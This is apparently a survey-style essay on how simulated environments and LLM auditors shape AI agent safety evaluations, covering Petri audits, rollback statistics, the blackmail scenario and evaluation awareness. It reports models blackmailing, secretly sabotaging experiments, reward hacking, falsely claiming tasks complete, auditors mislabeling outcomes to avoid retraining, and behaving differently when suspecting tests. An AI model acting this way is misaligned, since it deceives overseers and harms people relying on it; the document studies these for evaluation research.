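The result for Sonnet fits the idea that the auditor had been creating some of the refusals, but the result for Opus does not. Souly and colleagues made both edits together, so we can't tell which one mattered. Still, the results show that an evaluator can't correct for this kind of pressure by assuming it always raises the rate.

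The auditor's pressure also failed to produce any confirmed sabotage by the four models that Souly and colleagues tested. An auditor can steer events towards a particular ending, but the agent still has to act, and in these tests the pressure led to refusals. A language-model grader flagged a few runs, but people reviewed a sample of these and judged them all to be false alarms.

The auditor can also put pressure on the agent by repeating a request. In some runs the agent worked without a user and could call a tool to declare its task complete. The two newer Claude models often called it without having attempted the task. The auditor then sent automatic notices asking the agent to continue, and had to send at least five before trying a different approach. Some agents reconsidered after two or three notices and began the work. If the test had stopped after one notice, it would have recorded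 more refusals from the same agents.

### What the auditor has read

An auditor works from reference material as well as the wording of its instructions. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) varied the reference material and kept the instructions the same. They used Petri to test coding agents for reward hacking, meaning here that an agent makes a project's checks report success without doing the work. They also tested for sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests.

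In one condition the auditor had no extra material. In another it could browse a real codebase, a small open-source tool for checking database scripts. In a third it could read records of the same agent taking a related benchmark, along with the abstract of that benchmark's paper. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 served as auditors, and each tested two agents. Three judges scored every run from 1 to 10. These are the average scores for reward hacking, each from about 20 runs.

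| Auditor and agent | No extra material | Codebase | Benchmark records and abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol testing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol testing Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 testing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 testing Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

In the bottom row, the same auditor testing the same agent produced an average of 1.3 or 9.1, depending on what the auditor could read. The choice of auditor mattered too. With no extra material, Grok 4.5 scored 1.7 when GPT-5.6 Sol tested it and 4.8 when another copy of Grok 4.5 did.

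Across all four pairs, the codebase multiplied the odds of a higher score by 0.28, and the benchmark records with the abstract multiplied them by 24.7. The scores in the top two rows were already close to the minimum of 1, so the codebase could hardly lower them.

Slater and colleagues expected the records to help by showing how a particular agent tends to behave. But when they gave the auditor only the abstract, most of the increase remained. The abstract describes coding tasks whose tests contradict the written specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. It may have given the auditor a plot in which reward hacking was the only way to succeed.

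Slater and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger collection of codebases and five differently worded seed instructions from an earlier study. With the same judges, the codebases lowered reward hacking in three of the four pairs, but the benchmark records no longer raised it. This may be because the new instructions already gave the auditor a workable plot, though the researchers didn't test this explanation.

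They suggest two reasons for the effect of the codebase. The codebase may tie the auditor to a scenario less suited to reward hacking, or the agent may cheat less when the project looks real. The judges rated realism higher in the two pairs where reward hacking fell, which is consistent with either reason.

Neither kind of material had a consistent effect on sycophancy or harmful compliance. The reward-hacking figures reflect everything an auditor does, including which task it chooses, which details it plants and how it decides outcomes left open. They show how much an audit's result can depend on the auditor, but not how much of that dependence comes from narrative favoritism in the strict sense.

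An auditor may also have a preference that nobody wrote into its brief. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) asked Petri auditors to end each audit by labelling whether the agent had followed its operator's instructions. The agents had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When told that this label would lead to training that removed such refusals, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all 10 of its runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 7 of 10, and GPT-5.4 in none. When told instead that the "compliant" label would lead to that training, the auditors gave no wrong labels in 30 runs.

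Petri normally uses a separate judge for scoring, so an ordinary audit does not depend on the auditor's label. But the auditor still writes the events. If it would misreport an outcome to protect a behaviour it approves of, it might also steer the scenario for the same reason, though Lynch and colleagues did not test this.

### Selection by rollback

Even an auditor that decides every outcome fairly can distort a result by choosing which version of events to keep. Souly and colleagues report that Petri's auditor often rolls the conversation back when the agent refuses or mentions being tested, and each new attempt creates another branch.

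Suppose that in any one branch the agent has a 5% chance of shipping the seals without approval. If the branches are independent, the chance of at least one violation in k branches is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ

For nine branches this gives 37%. The agent is no more inclined to break the rule than before, but the auditor has given it nine opportunities.

Souly and colleagues therefore report three figures. The last-branch figure covers only the final branch of each audit. The any-branch figure counts an audit if the behaviour appeared in any of its branches, and the average is the share of an audit's branches in which it appeared. If an agent asks for approval in two branches and ships without it in the third and last, the audit scores 1 on the last branch, 1 on any branch and one third on average.

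The auditor's stopping rule affects how these figures relate to the true 5%. The table compares an auditor that always makes nine attempts with one that stops at the first violation, or after nine attempts if it finds none.

| Figure reported | Always nine branches | Stops at the first violation |
|---|---|---|
| Last branch | 5% | 37% |
| Any branch | 37% | 37% |
| Average over branches, then over audits | 5% | 13% |
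| All violations divided by all branches | 5% | 5% |

Averaging the audits' rates gives 13% because an audit that finds a violation in its first branch stops there and scores 100%, without running the eight clean branches that might have followed. Dividing the total violations by the total branches across all audits avoids this. In 1,000 audits, the auditor that stops early would find about 370 violations in about 7,400 branches, which is 5% again. If some scenarios are harder than others, this method gives more weight to those where the auditor runs more branches.

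The any-branch rate can also make a cautious agent look worse. Suppose two agents each have a 5% chance of a violation per branch, but one refuses more often, so the auditor rolls back more. If the agent that refuses more has nine branches and the other has two, their any-branch rates are 37% and 10%.

Real branches are not independent. They share an opening, and if it largely decides how the agent behaves, nine branches amount to little more than one attempt and 37% is too high. The auditor also remembers what failed, and if it learns from each refusal, later branches are more likely to succeed and 37% is too low.

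The right count depends on the question. To check for sabotage, Souly and colleagues counted runs that the grader flagged in any branch, which makes their finding of no confirmed cases stronger evidence. When they compared two versions of their set-up for signs that the agent suspected a test, they looked only at the last branch, because they wanted to know how well the auditor could find a branch without such signs. That figure would understate how often the agent became suspicious at any point in the run.

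### The blackmail scenario

People can also build an ending into a test before it starts. The best-known example is Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic misalignment*. The agent, Alex, is an email assistant at a fictional company, with instructions to serve American interests. Alex learns from the company's emails that a new executive, Kyle, will replace it that afternoon with a system that has different goals, and that Kyle is having an affair.

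In the main experiments, the agent received all the emails as fixed text, with no simulator playing the company, and then chose what to do. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail in 96 of 100 runs, GPT-4.1 in 80, GPT-4o in 15, and Llama 4 Maverick in none.

The researchers had repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that Kyle's likely successors shared his views. The researchers wanted blackmail to look like the agent's only way to protect its goal, so that they could compare one behaviour across models.

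Critics objected that the details allowed only one ending. They argued that the affair has no use in the story except as leverage, and that the deadline and the unreachable board rule out any other course of action. On this view, a model that has learned from a great deal of fiction recognises the set-up and writes the next scene. Anthropic raised a similar concern, which it called a "Chekhov's gun" effect, after the playwright's rule that a gun on stage should eventually go off. The prompts put the important facts close together, which may have inclined the models to use all of them.

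Anthropic defends the result with control runs that kept the affair but removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals. No model committed blackmail in these runs, so the affair alone was not enough to cause it. But removing the threat also removes the story in which blackmail comes next, so the control can't show whether an agent that blackmails is protecting its goal or completing a plot.

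In another experiment, researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real. The model committed blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that the scenario was a test. A model knowingly playing along with fiction would probably show the opposite pattern. However, Anthropic warns that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour. A model could also follow the conventions of a story without describing it as one.

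The plot alone probably doesn't decide the outcome, since GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick read the same emails and rarely or never took the harmful action the plot invited. But changes to the plot also had large effects. When the replacement system shared the agent's goals and the agent had no special instructions, GPT-4.1's rate of harmful action fell from 80% to about zero, while Claude Opus 4's fell only to 86%.

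Part of the dispute is about the test's purpose. Anthropic presented it as a stress test and reported no known cases in real use. A member of its alignment team later said that the point was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The strongest defence of the test is that developers train their models not to blackmail people, and that training should hold even in a contrived situation. The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat 96% as a typical rate, but the test still showed that the training failed. According to Lynch and colleagues, Anthropic has since made substantial progress on this test.

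In their follow-up, they used Petri and paid more attention to who introduces the idea of misbehaving. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company finds that a safety result is misleading and must decide whether to leak the evidence. The seed instruction forbade the auditor's characters to suggest or hint at a leak. In the final version, Claude Opus 4.5 leaked nothing in 20 runs. The same model had leaked more often in earlier versions, in which a human colleague played a more active part.

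A scenario can also supply the agent's motive by giving it a past. In another test by Lynch and colleagues, the agent reads that it has worked on a research project for two months and has objected twice to an experiment, after which the project leader restricted its right to post. Lynch and colleagues wrote those objections, so the agent had not chosen to make them. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Still, ten of the other eleven models, given the same kind of history, never used secret sabotage in 200 runs combined.

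### When an auditor may steer

Whether steering is a fault depends on what the test is meant to find out. The essay *contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* defends the blackmail test by arguing that it was meant to find out whether a dangerous behaviour exists at all and what framing brings it out, not which behaviour is most common. For that purpose, a researcher may try hundreds of prompts and keep the one that works, much as a software tester may try strange inputs until a program crashes.

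An estimate of how often a behaviour occurs needs more. The rate in real use is a sum over all the situations s that an agent might meet:

rate in use = Σₛ P(s) · P(behaviour | s)

A search looks for situations in which the model often shows the behavior being tested, but it doesn't measure how often those situations arise. If a scenario with a 96% blackmail rate arose in one of every million deployments, it would add about one case of blackmail per million deployments. Steering during the run also changes how often the behavior occurs within a scenario, because the auditor may settle open outcomes in ways the real world would not.

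An auditor searching for violations may choose the situation, invent pressures and roll back the simulation any number of times, but it still has to leave the agent a real choice and keep the facts consistent. If the simulated manager approves a shipment and the simulator later treats it as unapproved, the apparent violation isn't real. An auditor estimating a rate has to take its situations from real use or weight them to match it, settle open outcomes by fixed rules or fixed odds, and count every run.

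Many studies do some of both. Lynch and colleagues first searched for scenarios that produced failures, then ran each one 20 times per model. The resulting failure rates apply within a scenario and include the effect of the auditor's steering. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates, because they tailored the scenarios to the models they were working with, and other models might fail in a slightly different version. With only 20 runs, a model that never failed could also still have a true failure rate of up to about 16%, by the 95% interval they use.

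Researchers can also measure how much effort a search takes. The essay suggests measuring how long it takes people to bring out a behaviour. In an automated audit, the equivalent would be the number of branches needed to get the first success. If each branch has a 5% chance of success, an auditor needs 20 branches on average, and at 0.5% it needs 200. This number would depend on both the auditor and the agent. In Slater and colleagues' experiments, the same agent behaved very differently with a different auditor, or when the same auditor had a different page to read.

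## Opportunities that the test world offers or withholds

An agent can use only the opportunities that its test world contains. In a simulated stockroom, for example, it can't ask for approval if there is no manager, and it can't misuse an override tool that doesn't exist. The simulator often sets these details when it generates the world, so it can raise or lower the agent's score before the agent acts. Researchers who study games and interactive stories have asked the related question of what gives players influence over a story. They call this influence "agency", which in this sense doesn't refer to AI agents.

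### Means, reasons and a working model

Scholars usually trace the idea of agency to Janet Murray's book *Hamlet on the Holodeck* (1997), which defines it as "the satisfying power to take meaningful action" and see the results. *Agency Reconsidered* (Wardrip-Fruin, Mateas and colleagues, 2009) quotes Murray's example of activity without agency, a board game of chance whose players spin dials, move pieces and exchange money without choosing any of it. Her example of a game with a lot of agency is chess.

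In *A preliminary poetics for interactive drama and games*, Mateas (2001) argues that players feel agency when a game's material and formal affordances are in balance. Material affordances are the objects, characters and controls that let players act. Formal affordances come from the plot and give players reasons to choose particular actions. The word "affordance" comes from interface design, where it means an action that an object makes both possible and obvious, such as lifting a teapot by its handle.

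The adventure game *Zork Grand Inquisitor* gives players many places to visit and objects to collect, but little reason to prefer one action to another, so they wander, trying odd combinations. Adding more objects would not help. In the shooting game *Quake*, everything that moves tries to kill the player, who can run, pick up weapons and shoot back. Nothing in the game suggests talking to a monster, and the controls don't allow it.

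Wardrip-Fruin and colleagues add that the program needs a working model of whatever it represents. They compare the city-building game *SimCity* with ELIZA, an early program that imitates a therapist. ELIZA lets people type anything, but builds many of its replies by rearranging their words. A request for help can produce "do you want to be able to ask I for help", which breaks the illusion. *SimCity* doesn't match what players expect of city planning either, but its model of a city is consistent, so players can learn how it works by experimenting.

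Like ELIZA, a language model that simulates the environment accepts any input. People who use ELIZA soon discover its limits, but the model's replies are much more convincing, so an agent may never find out that there is no stock system behind them.

### Felt influence and actual influence

People who play a story once may not be able to tell how much they influenced it. In *Achieving the Illusion of Agency*, Fendt, Harrison and colleagues tested this with three versions of a short text adventure in which a monster hunter makes six decisions, each with two options.

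| Version | Players | What a choice does |
|---|---|---|
| Branching | 52 | Two of the six choices change the later story |
| Linear with feedback | 54 | Each option gets its own reply, but the same story follows |
| Linear with minimal feedback | 44 | Both options get the same short reply, and the same story follows |

The players then answered five questions about their influence on the story. The branching version scored significantly higher than the version with minimal feedback on all five, but significantly higher than the linear version with feedback on only one, which asked whether different choices would have changed the story. Fendt and colleagues conclude that feedback preserves most of the sense of agency.

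The evidence for that is weaker than it seems. The version with feedback also scored higher than the one with minimal feedback, but on only one question, so its players may have felt something in between. The groups also differed in gender, with women making up 32 of the 52 players in the branching group and 7 of the 54 in the feedback group.

In all three versions, choosing between a forest and a mountain range felt more important than choosing between a sword and a crossbow. *Foreseeing Meaningful Choices* (Cardona-Rivera, Robertson and colleagues, 2014) tested one explanation for this on 88 players of a new story. Players reported more agency when the options seemed to lead to different places, times, goals or characters. One such choice was whether to chase an intruder or stay behind while a guard nursed his wound.

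Getting a welcome outcome may also feel like having influence. *A Computational Model of Perceived Agency in Video Games* (Thue, Bulitko and colleagues, 2011) tested this on 141 students with a 45-minute fantasy game. Every player had the same actual influence, with each key decision ruling out half of the scenes in a later part of the story. A program learned each player's preferred style, such as fighting or sneaking, and recommended events to suit it. Players who got the recommended events rated their influence at 4.07 out of 5 on average, against 3.78 for the others.

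That result is statistically significant (p = 0.039), but Thue and colleagues got it only after regrouping their players. They had randomly assigned half of the players to get events chosen for them and the other half to get a copy of another player's events. These groups averaged 4.05 and 3.89, a difference that could be chance. The gap grew when they moved 15 players from the second group to the first because those players' copied events happened to be the recommended ones.

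Mateas describes how a first-time player of a drama that always follows the same plot may feel that their choices influence it, while someone who watches many players sees that the choices don't matter. An evaluator who reads many transcripts is in a similar position. But when an auditor invents a new world for every run, the runs differ in so many ways that a fixed outcome is hard to spot.

The evaluator can check whether the agent's choices affect the simulated world by returning to a decision and continuing the run both ways. In the stockroom, the agent could ask the manager for approval in 10 continuations, and the evaluator could make it skip asking in 10 others. If the order ships without trouble in 9 of 10 either way, asking makes no difference to the simulated world. The lack of effect can matter even when the score depends only on whether the agent asks, because an agent that has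 asked twice and seen no effect has less reason to ask again.

### Four kinds of unrealistic opportunity

Mateas was writing about players, so applying the idea of balance to agent tests is an extrapolation. In a test, the means are the tools, files and people the agent can reach, and the reasons are its task, its rules and any pressure in the scenario. A test with many tools and a vague task resembles *Zork*, and an agent that wanders around in it reveals little about its ability. If the agent has a strong reason to act and only one action that would help, as critics said of the blackmail scenario, the result may reflect the scenario more than the agent.

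A test world should have roughly the same mix of opportunities as the workplace it represents, which is less neatly balanced than *Quake*. People at work often have a reason to act but lack the means, such as when an urgent order arrives while the manager is out. They also have means they have no reason to use, such as a delete button that nobody needs to press. A test can misrepresent the workplace by making an opportunity too convenient, leaving one out, accepting actions that a real system would reject, or removing the consequences of an action.

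The effect on scores depends on how the evaluator calculates them. Suppose the capability score is the share of runs in which order 118 ships, and the safety score is the share in which the agent breaks no rule.

An opportunity is too convenient when the agent can use it with less effort or risk than in real life. For example, the simulator might add an `override_approval` tool that anyone can use, although a real warehouse would require a supervisor's code and log the call. More orders then ship because the agent doesn't have to wait for the manager, but the safety score falls because breaking the approval rule takes only one call.

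Suppose an agent has to ship an order of 5 units, and shipments above 4 units need a manager's approval. If the simulated world has no manager, the agent has no honest way to ship the order. A careful agent reports that it can't continue and fails the capability test. Another agent might split the order into shipments of 4 and 1, and the judge then has to decide whether that breaks the rule. That question might never have come up if the agent could have asked someone. A missing opportunity can also make an agent look safer. For example, if the ship tool blocks every unapproved order, the agent has no chance to ship one without approval.

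A world is too permissive when the simulator accepts commands that a real system would reject. For example, the agent might call an `approve_shipment` tool that isn't on its list, and the simulator might reply that the shipment is approved. The ALFWorld simulator made a similar mistake when it accepted an invalid "put" command. Accepting invalid commands raises the capability score because bad plans work. It can also lower the safety score because an attempt that a real system would have stopped becomes a completed violation. The agent also never gets the error message that might have sent it back to the manager.

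Some interactive dramas change the story to suit the player. In *Towards Enhanced Immersion and Agency for LLM-based Interactive Drama* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a language model reviews the player's behaviour every five steps and can then change or add one upcoming plot point to fit what the player seems to want. This gives the player more influence, but in a test it could create an opportunity just because the agent was looking for one.

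Finally, an action may have no consequences in the simulated world. An agent could reserve all 12 seals for order 118 to make sure it doesn't run out. In a real stockroom other customers would go without, but the simulated one may have no other customers, so the waste harms no one and the capability score may rise. Measured safety may rise or fall. If nobody complains about unapproved shipments, the agent has less reason to avoid them. But a manager who approves every request instantly can make the agent look more careful than it would be at work.

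| Fault | In the stockroom | Capability score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too convenient | An override tool that anyone can use | Rises | Falls |
| Missing, honest route | No manager to ask | Falls | Usually falls |
| Missing, forbidden route | No way to ship without approval | Little change | Rises |
| Too permissive | Any command works | Rises | Usually falls |
| Without consequence | No other customers, no complaints, no waiting | Rises | Either way |

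Convenient and permissive worlds make an agent look both more capable and less safe. If half the scenarios in a test have these faults, the agent will tend to complete more tasks and break more rules in that half. An evaluator could mistake this pattern for evidence that agents get more done in real workplaces by breaking rules.

*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how well generated worlds supply the means to do a task honestly. The benchmark tests whether agents secretly pursue their own goals while doing ordinary work. Language models wrote its 400 scenarios, each with a task, a set of simulated tools and a long-term goal that might tempt the agent. Human reviewers rated 40 of the scenarios on a scale from 1 to 4. Average ratings were 3.83 for the plausibility of the settings and 3.88 for that of the roles, but only 2.93 for whether the tools were appropriate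 and 2.70 for whether the agent could solve the task.

Ruan and colleagues wanted every task to be solvable without scheming, so that an impossible task could not cause bad behaviour. The ratings suggest that some scenarios did not meet this requirement. A language model had judged 97% of a larger sample internally consistent, so a world can apparently be free of contradictions and still lack a good way to do the task.

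### When agents miss the opportunity

An agent also has to notice an opportunity before it can use or refuse it. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added a filter for unrealistic auditor messages and revised the seed instructions to make audits look less like tests. One common revision was to make opportunities for bad behaviour less obvious and introduce them later in the conversation.

Anthropic then audited ten models with the old and new versions. Most models misbehaved about as often as before, but several showed less unprompted initiative, meaning surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had asked for, especially with both changes in place. Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts and concluded that this was probably because the opportunities now appeared among ordinary material, and some models missed or ignored them.

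A lower rate of this kind doesn't show that the agents behave better. The overall rate is the product of two probabilities:

P(acts) = P(notices) · P(acts | has noticed)

Suppose the stockroom's override tool appears in the agent's list of tools in the first version of the test world, but only in the middle of a long maintenance email in the revised version. In this invented example, the rate of misuse could fall from 18% to 10% in two ways.

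| | Notices the tool | Uses it after noticing | Uses it overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the tool list | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| In the email, same tendency | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| In the email, stronger tendency | 40% | 25% | 10% |

In the last row, agents that notice the tool are more likely to misuse it than before, but the overall rate is lower because fewer agents read the email that mentions it, which is not evidence of restraint. If real warehouses mention their override tools only in such emails, 10% may be the better estimate of how often misuse would happen in practice. But if a later version of the agent reads its email more thoroughly, the rate could return to 18% even if the agent is no more willing to break the rule.

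Ignoring an opportunity is different from missing it, because an agent that sees the tool and leaves it alone may be following the rule. Evaluators can separate the two cases by recording whether the agent opened the email and reporting the rate of misuse among runs in which it did. The comparison is still imperfect because runs in which an agent reads everything may differ in other ways. A better design would randomly assign runs to have the email come first or late, with everything else the same.

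Anthropic suggests trying new seed instructions on older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which more readily take opportunities to misbehave. If even these models never take an opportunity, it may be too well hidden. Anthropic also warns that Petri's absolute scores depend on how many seed instructions could plausibly bring out a behaviour, a number it calls "largely arbitrary", so it uses the scores mainly to compare models. Even a comparison can mislead if one model notices more of the opportunities than another.

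### When the world offers more to work with

In another experiment, agents took more initiative when the simulated world was more detailed. *ANCHOR* (Song and Qi, 2026) tests agents that work through a computer's command line. A language model plays a malicious user who asks for help with crimes taken from US court records, and another model simulates applications such as email and databases.

In the basic version, the auditor could not adapt this environment to the scenario. Song and Qi then gave it tools to write project instructions for the agent, fill the agent's working folder with ordinary files such as expense reports and meeting notes, and create what look like a company's internal applications. They ran both versions on 30 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent. The agent eventually complied in every run, so the versions differed in what it did afterwards. Language-model judges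 gave these average scores out of 100.

| Measure | Basic version | With the added tools |
|---|---|---|
| Harm: how much the agent helped with the crime | 98.6 | 88.2 |
| Catastrophic risk: how large the resulting damage could be | 65.7 | 83.7 |
| Combined harm and risk | 82.1 | 85.9 |
| Execution autonomy: how far the agent went beyond the request | 29.6 | 55.2 |

The combined score is the average of the first two rows, because no run ended in refusal. It rose only slightly because the agent gave somewhat less direct help with the crime, which partly offset an increase in the damage its output could have done. The agent also did much more than the user had asked for.

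Song and Qi attribute the higher risk to the agent producing more complete work when the setting looks real. The added company database and file server also let the agent build things it couldn't build without them, even if it found both settings equally believable. The judges may also have imagined greater damage because the invented company was more detailed. Song and Qi added all three tools together, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. A follow-up could do so by adding realistic files that don't help with the task in one version, and useful applications with no background material in another.

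In Petri 2.0, changes made to add realism hid the opportunities, and some agents missed them. In ANCHOR, the user asked for the crime outright, so the agent could hardly miss the opportunity, and the changes gave it more means to act. Added realism can therefore move a safety score in either direction, depending partly on whether the change makes an opportunity easier to find or use.

Wardrip-Fruin and colleagues describe Steven Dow's study of the drama game *Façade*, in which some players walked around a real set and saw the characters through a headset. They felt more present than people who played on a desktop computer, but they also expected the characters to respond as real people would and found it harder to learn what the program could handle. An agent in a detailed simulated office might likewise look for a policy manual or a second manager that nobody created.

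### Why tests plant opportunities anyway

Evaluators have a reason to plant opportunities rather than wait for them to arise, because serious misbehaviour may need both a rare opportunity and a rare decision. Suppose an unguarded override turns up in one of every 500 stockroom runs, and the agent misuses it 10% of the time. Misuse then occurs in one of every 5,000 runs, and an evaluator would need about 15,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the evaluator planted an override in every run, 29 runs would be enough.

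*Deployment Simulation*, a method that estimates how often a model misbehaves in realistic conversations, has the same limit. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that direct testing has little statistical power when the behaviour is rare enough. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates instead. It measures the probability that each prompt brings out a behaviour, then uses the highest of these probabilities to forecast behaviour across many more prompts. For a long agent test, measuring even one such probability may take many runs. And if none of the sampled worlds contains an override, there is no misuse to extrapolate from.

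Some contrived elements are also necessary to a test's purpose. Anthropic gives the examples of unusual authority, sensitive information and conflicting goals, which many seed instructions need to bring out the behaviour being tested. It treats obviously planted traps differently, because an auditor can usually avoid them without changing the test's purpose.

A test can reasonably offer a rare opportunity more often than it occurs in real life, but its rarity doesn't justify making it easier to use. If real overrides need a supervisor's code and leave a log entry, the planted override should too, and the manager should still be there to ask. The evaluator can then weight the measured rate of misuse by how often such overrides occur at work, but this won't correct the result if the planted override is unrealistically easy to use.

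Evaluators can also vary an agent's reasons for scheming separately from its means. Ruan and colleagues switch the agent's long-term goal on and off and vary how much advice it gets on pursuing that goal. The explicit goal had the largest effect on whether agents schemed, and advice helped them act on it. Two models from the Qwen family schemed in nearly every run after a light hint, while o1 and o4-mini needed detailed guidance to reach similar rates. Without the hint, a low rate could mean that an agent was unwilling to scheme or that it saw no way to.

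Ruan and colleagues' selection method may have favoured scenarios that agents can't complete honestly. They gave agents a long-term goal and a light hint, and kept a scenario only if at least one of four models schemed in it. An agent that can't finish its task honestly has an extra reason to scheme, so a scenario with a missing tool might be more likely to pass this filter. That could help explain why reviewers gave low scores for solvability, although nobody has compared the scenarios that passed with those that didn't. Researchers could catch some of the flawed scenarios by running each one again without the goal and the hint, and discarding it if no agent can complete the task honestly.

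## When the agent doubts that the world is real

Simulator errors and overly convenient opportunities can also reveal that the environment is a test. In the stockroom, an agent might doubt that the warehouse is real if it notices a stock count that changes for no reason, a manager who approves everything within a second, or an override tool with no password. Its behaviour may then depend on that doubt as well as on the task.

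### Two kinds of doubt

Evaluation awareness is an agent's recognition that someone is testing it. Simulation awareness is its belief that the systems, people or tool results it encounters are not real. Either can occur without the other. An agent in a real warehouse might suspect that its employer planted an order to see whether it asks for approval. An agent in a cybersecurity exercise might know that its targets are dummies but not suspect that anyone is testing its conduct as well as its skill.

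*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) measured an agent's suspicion that it is being tested separately from its doubt that the world is real, because the two can distort a result in opposite directions. An agent that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better than it would at work, so the test hides misbehaviour. If the agent thinks the customers don't exist, it may ship the seals without approval because nobody can be harmed, and the test then overstates misbehaviour.

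A simple formula shows how the two combine. Let p be the rate of misbehaviour when the agent takes the world at face value, pₑ the rate when it suspects a test of its conduct, and pₛ the rate when it thinks the world is unreal. If e and s are the shares of runs with each kind of doubt, and no run has both, the measured rate is

m = e·pₑ + s·pₛ + (1 − e − s)·p

In this invented example, p is 10%, pₑ is 2% and pₛ is 30%.

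| Runs that suspect a test (e) | Runs that think the world is unreal (s) | Measured rate (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 40% | 0% | 6.8% |
| 0% | 40% | 18% |
| 50% | 20% | 10% |

In the last row, the measured rate is right only because the two errors cancel out. A newer agent with the same three rates could score differently just because it is quicker to notice one kind of clue.

Real agents don't always follow this pattern. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which language models control simulated robots, found signs of evaluation awareness in 6% of the hazardous tasks where the model received feedback as it worked and its reasoning was visible. Episodes with such signs were less often unsafe. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 24% of them were unsafe, compared with 39% of episodes without such signs. But in one episode the model reasoned that the scene was a simulated test and that it should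 perhaps refuse, then decided that it was probably expected to pour the liquid, and poured it. An agent that thinks evaluators are grading its skill may conclude that they want the task finished even if that is unsafe.

The gap between 24% and 39% also doesn't show that suspicion made the model safer, because the episodes that looked most like tests may have had the most obvious hazards, which are easier to avoid. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes stronger evidence of a causal effect. When researchers edited a model's reasoning to remove its recognition that it was in a test, its covert misbehaviour increased.

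### Cues in the task and cues in the environment

In their April 2026 case study, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment, which includes the user's messages and the tool results. An email saying that the company will collapse unless order 118 ships within the hour makes the task look like a test, no matter how well the stock system works. If the stock system lists 12 seals both before and after shipping 5, the environment looks fake even when the order is ordinary.

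Suspicion that comes from the task may harm a test less than suspicion caused by errors in the simulation. An agent that suspects a test because of a dramatic email would probably also suspect one if it received the same email in real use, so its behaviour in the test could still be representative. A contradictory stock count occurs mostly in simulations, so an agent in real use would rarely have the suspicion it causes.

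Bayes' rule shows why evaluators can't remove task-driven suspicion by improving the environment:

odds of a test after the cue = odds of a test given the task × P(cue | test) / P(cue | real use)

Suppose the agent notices a glitch that is 1,000 times as likely in a test as in real software. If only 1 in 1,000 ordinary stock orders is a test, the glitch raises the probability of a test from 0.1% to about 50%. If the task is so unusual that 9 in 10 such cases are tests, the glitch raises the probability from 90% to 99.99%. Even with a flawless simulator, the probability in the second case would still be 90%.

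To isolate the environment's contribution, Souly and colleagues kept the tasks the same. They took records of the institute's own work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had a language model summarise each session's purpose. They then ran the same tasks in a simulated copy of Claude Code, built on Petri. Petri's auditor still generated the tool results, but the system prompt and tools closely matched the real product's.

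Models acting as judges then read one real and one simulated transcript and had to pick the simulated one. Most did worse than chance, and the best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. For routine coding, the simulation was nearly indistinguishable from real use. The judges did this poorly even though differences in style could have given some simulated transcripts away. The real transcripts all came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while each judge's simulated ones came from the judge's own model.

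Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the same simulator's version of the institute's research-sabotage scenarios less test-like than ordinary Petri's 74% of the time, but every model could still tell the simulated scenarios from the real coding sessions. In their explanations, the models often cited the sensitive, high-stakes situation. Because the real sessions were routine coding, a judge could often have identified the test from its subject alone.

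### Measuring suspicion and realism

The most direct measure of awareness is how often the agent mentions being tested in its reasoning or messages. Across the institute's April scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3% of cases with reasoning switched on, and the Opus 4.5 preview in 17.1%. The models often went on to treat the scenario as real, so a mention doesn't necessarily show a settled belief.

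GPT-5 had a rate of zero, but the institute couldn't read its reasoning, and it wrote little text when it called tools. An agent can also act on a suspicion that it never puts into words. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated tools sometimes missed Astra calling the environment simulated, even in visible reasoning, because it wrote its reasoning so differently from earlier models. Checking each message and each block of reasoning separately improved detection.

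Rollbacks can also hide the agent's suspicion. Petri's auditor often abandons a branch where the agent mentions a test, but the institute's April study notes that the auditor may only be keeping a branch where it can't see the suspicion.

The evaluator can instead ask the agent or a separate judge to read the transcript afterwards and say whether it comes from a test. But the question itself can suggest the answer. According to The Decoder's report on a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, a control question alone could alert a model to the test. The models also answered "test" more often than the data justified.

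Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, found the same problem. Their judge, which rated transcripts from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly real), sometimes gave confident "test" ratings to real coding sessions. Its scores also clustered around a few values, which makes it hard to tell whether a small change to the simulator has helped.

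They prefer a comparison. A judge reads a test transcript next to a real one, knows that exactly one is a test, and ranks them by realism. The evaluator repeats this with N real transcripts:

realism win rate = (number of pairs in which the judge ranks the test as more realistic) / N

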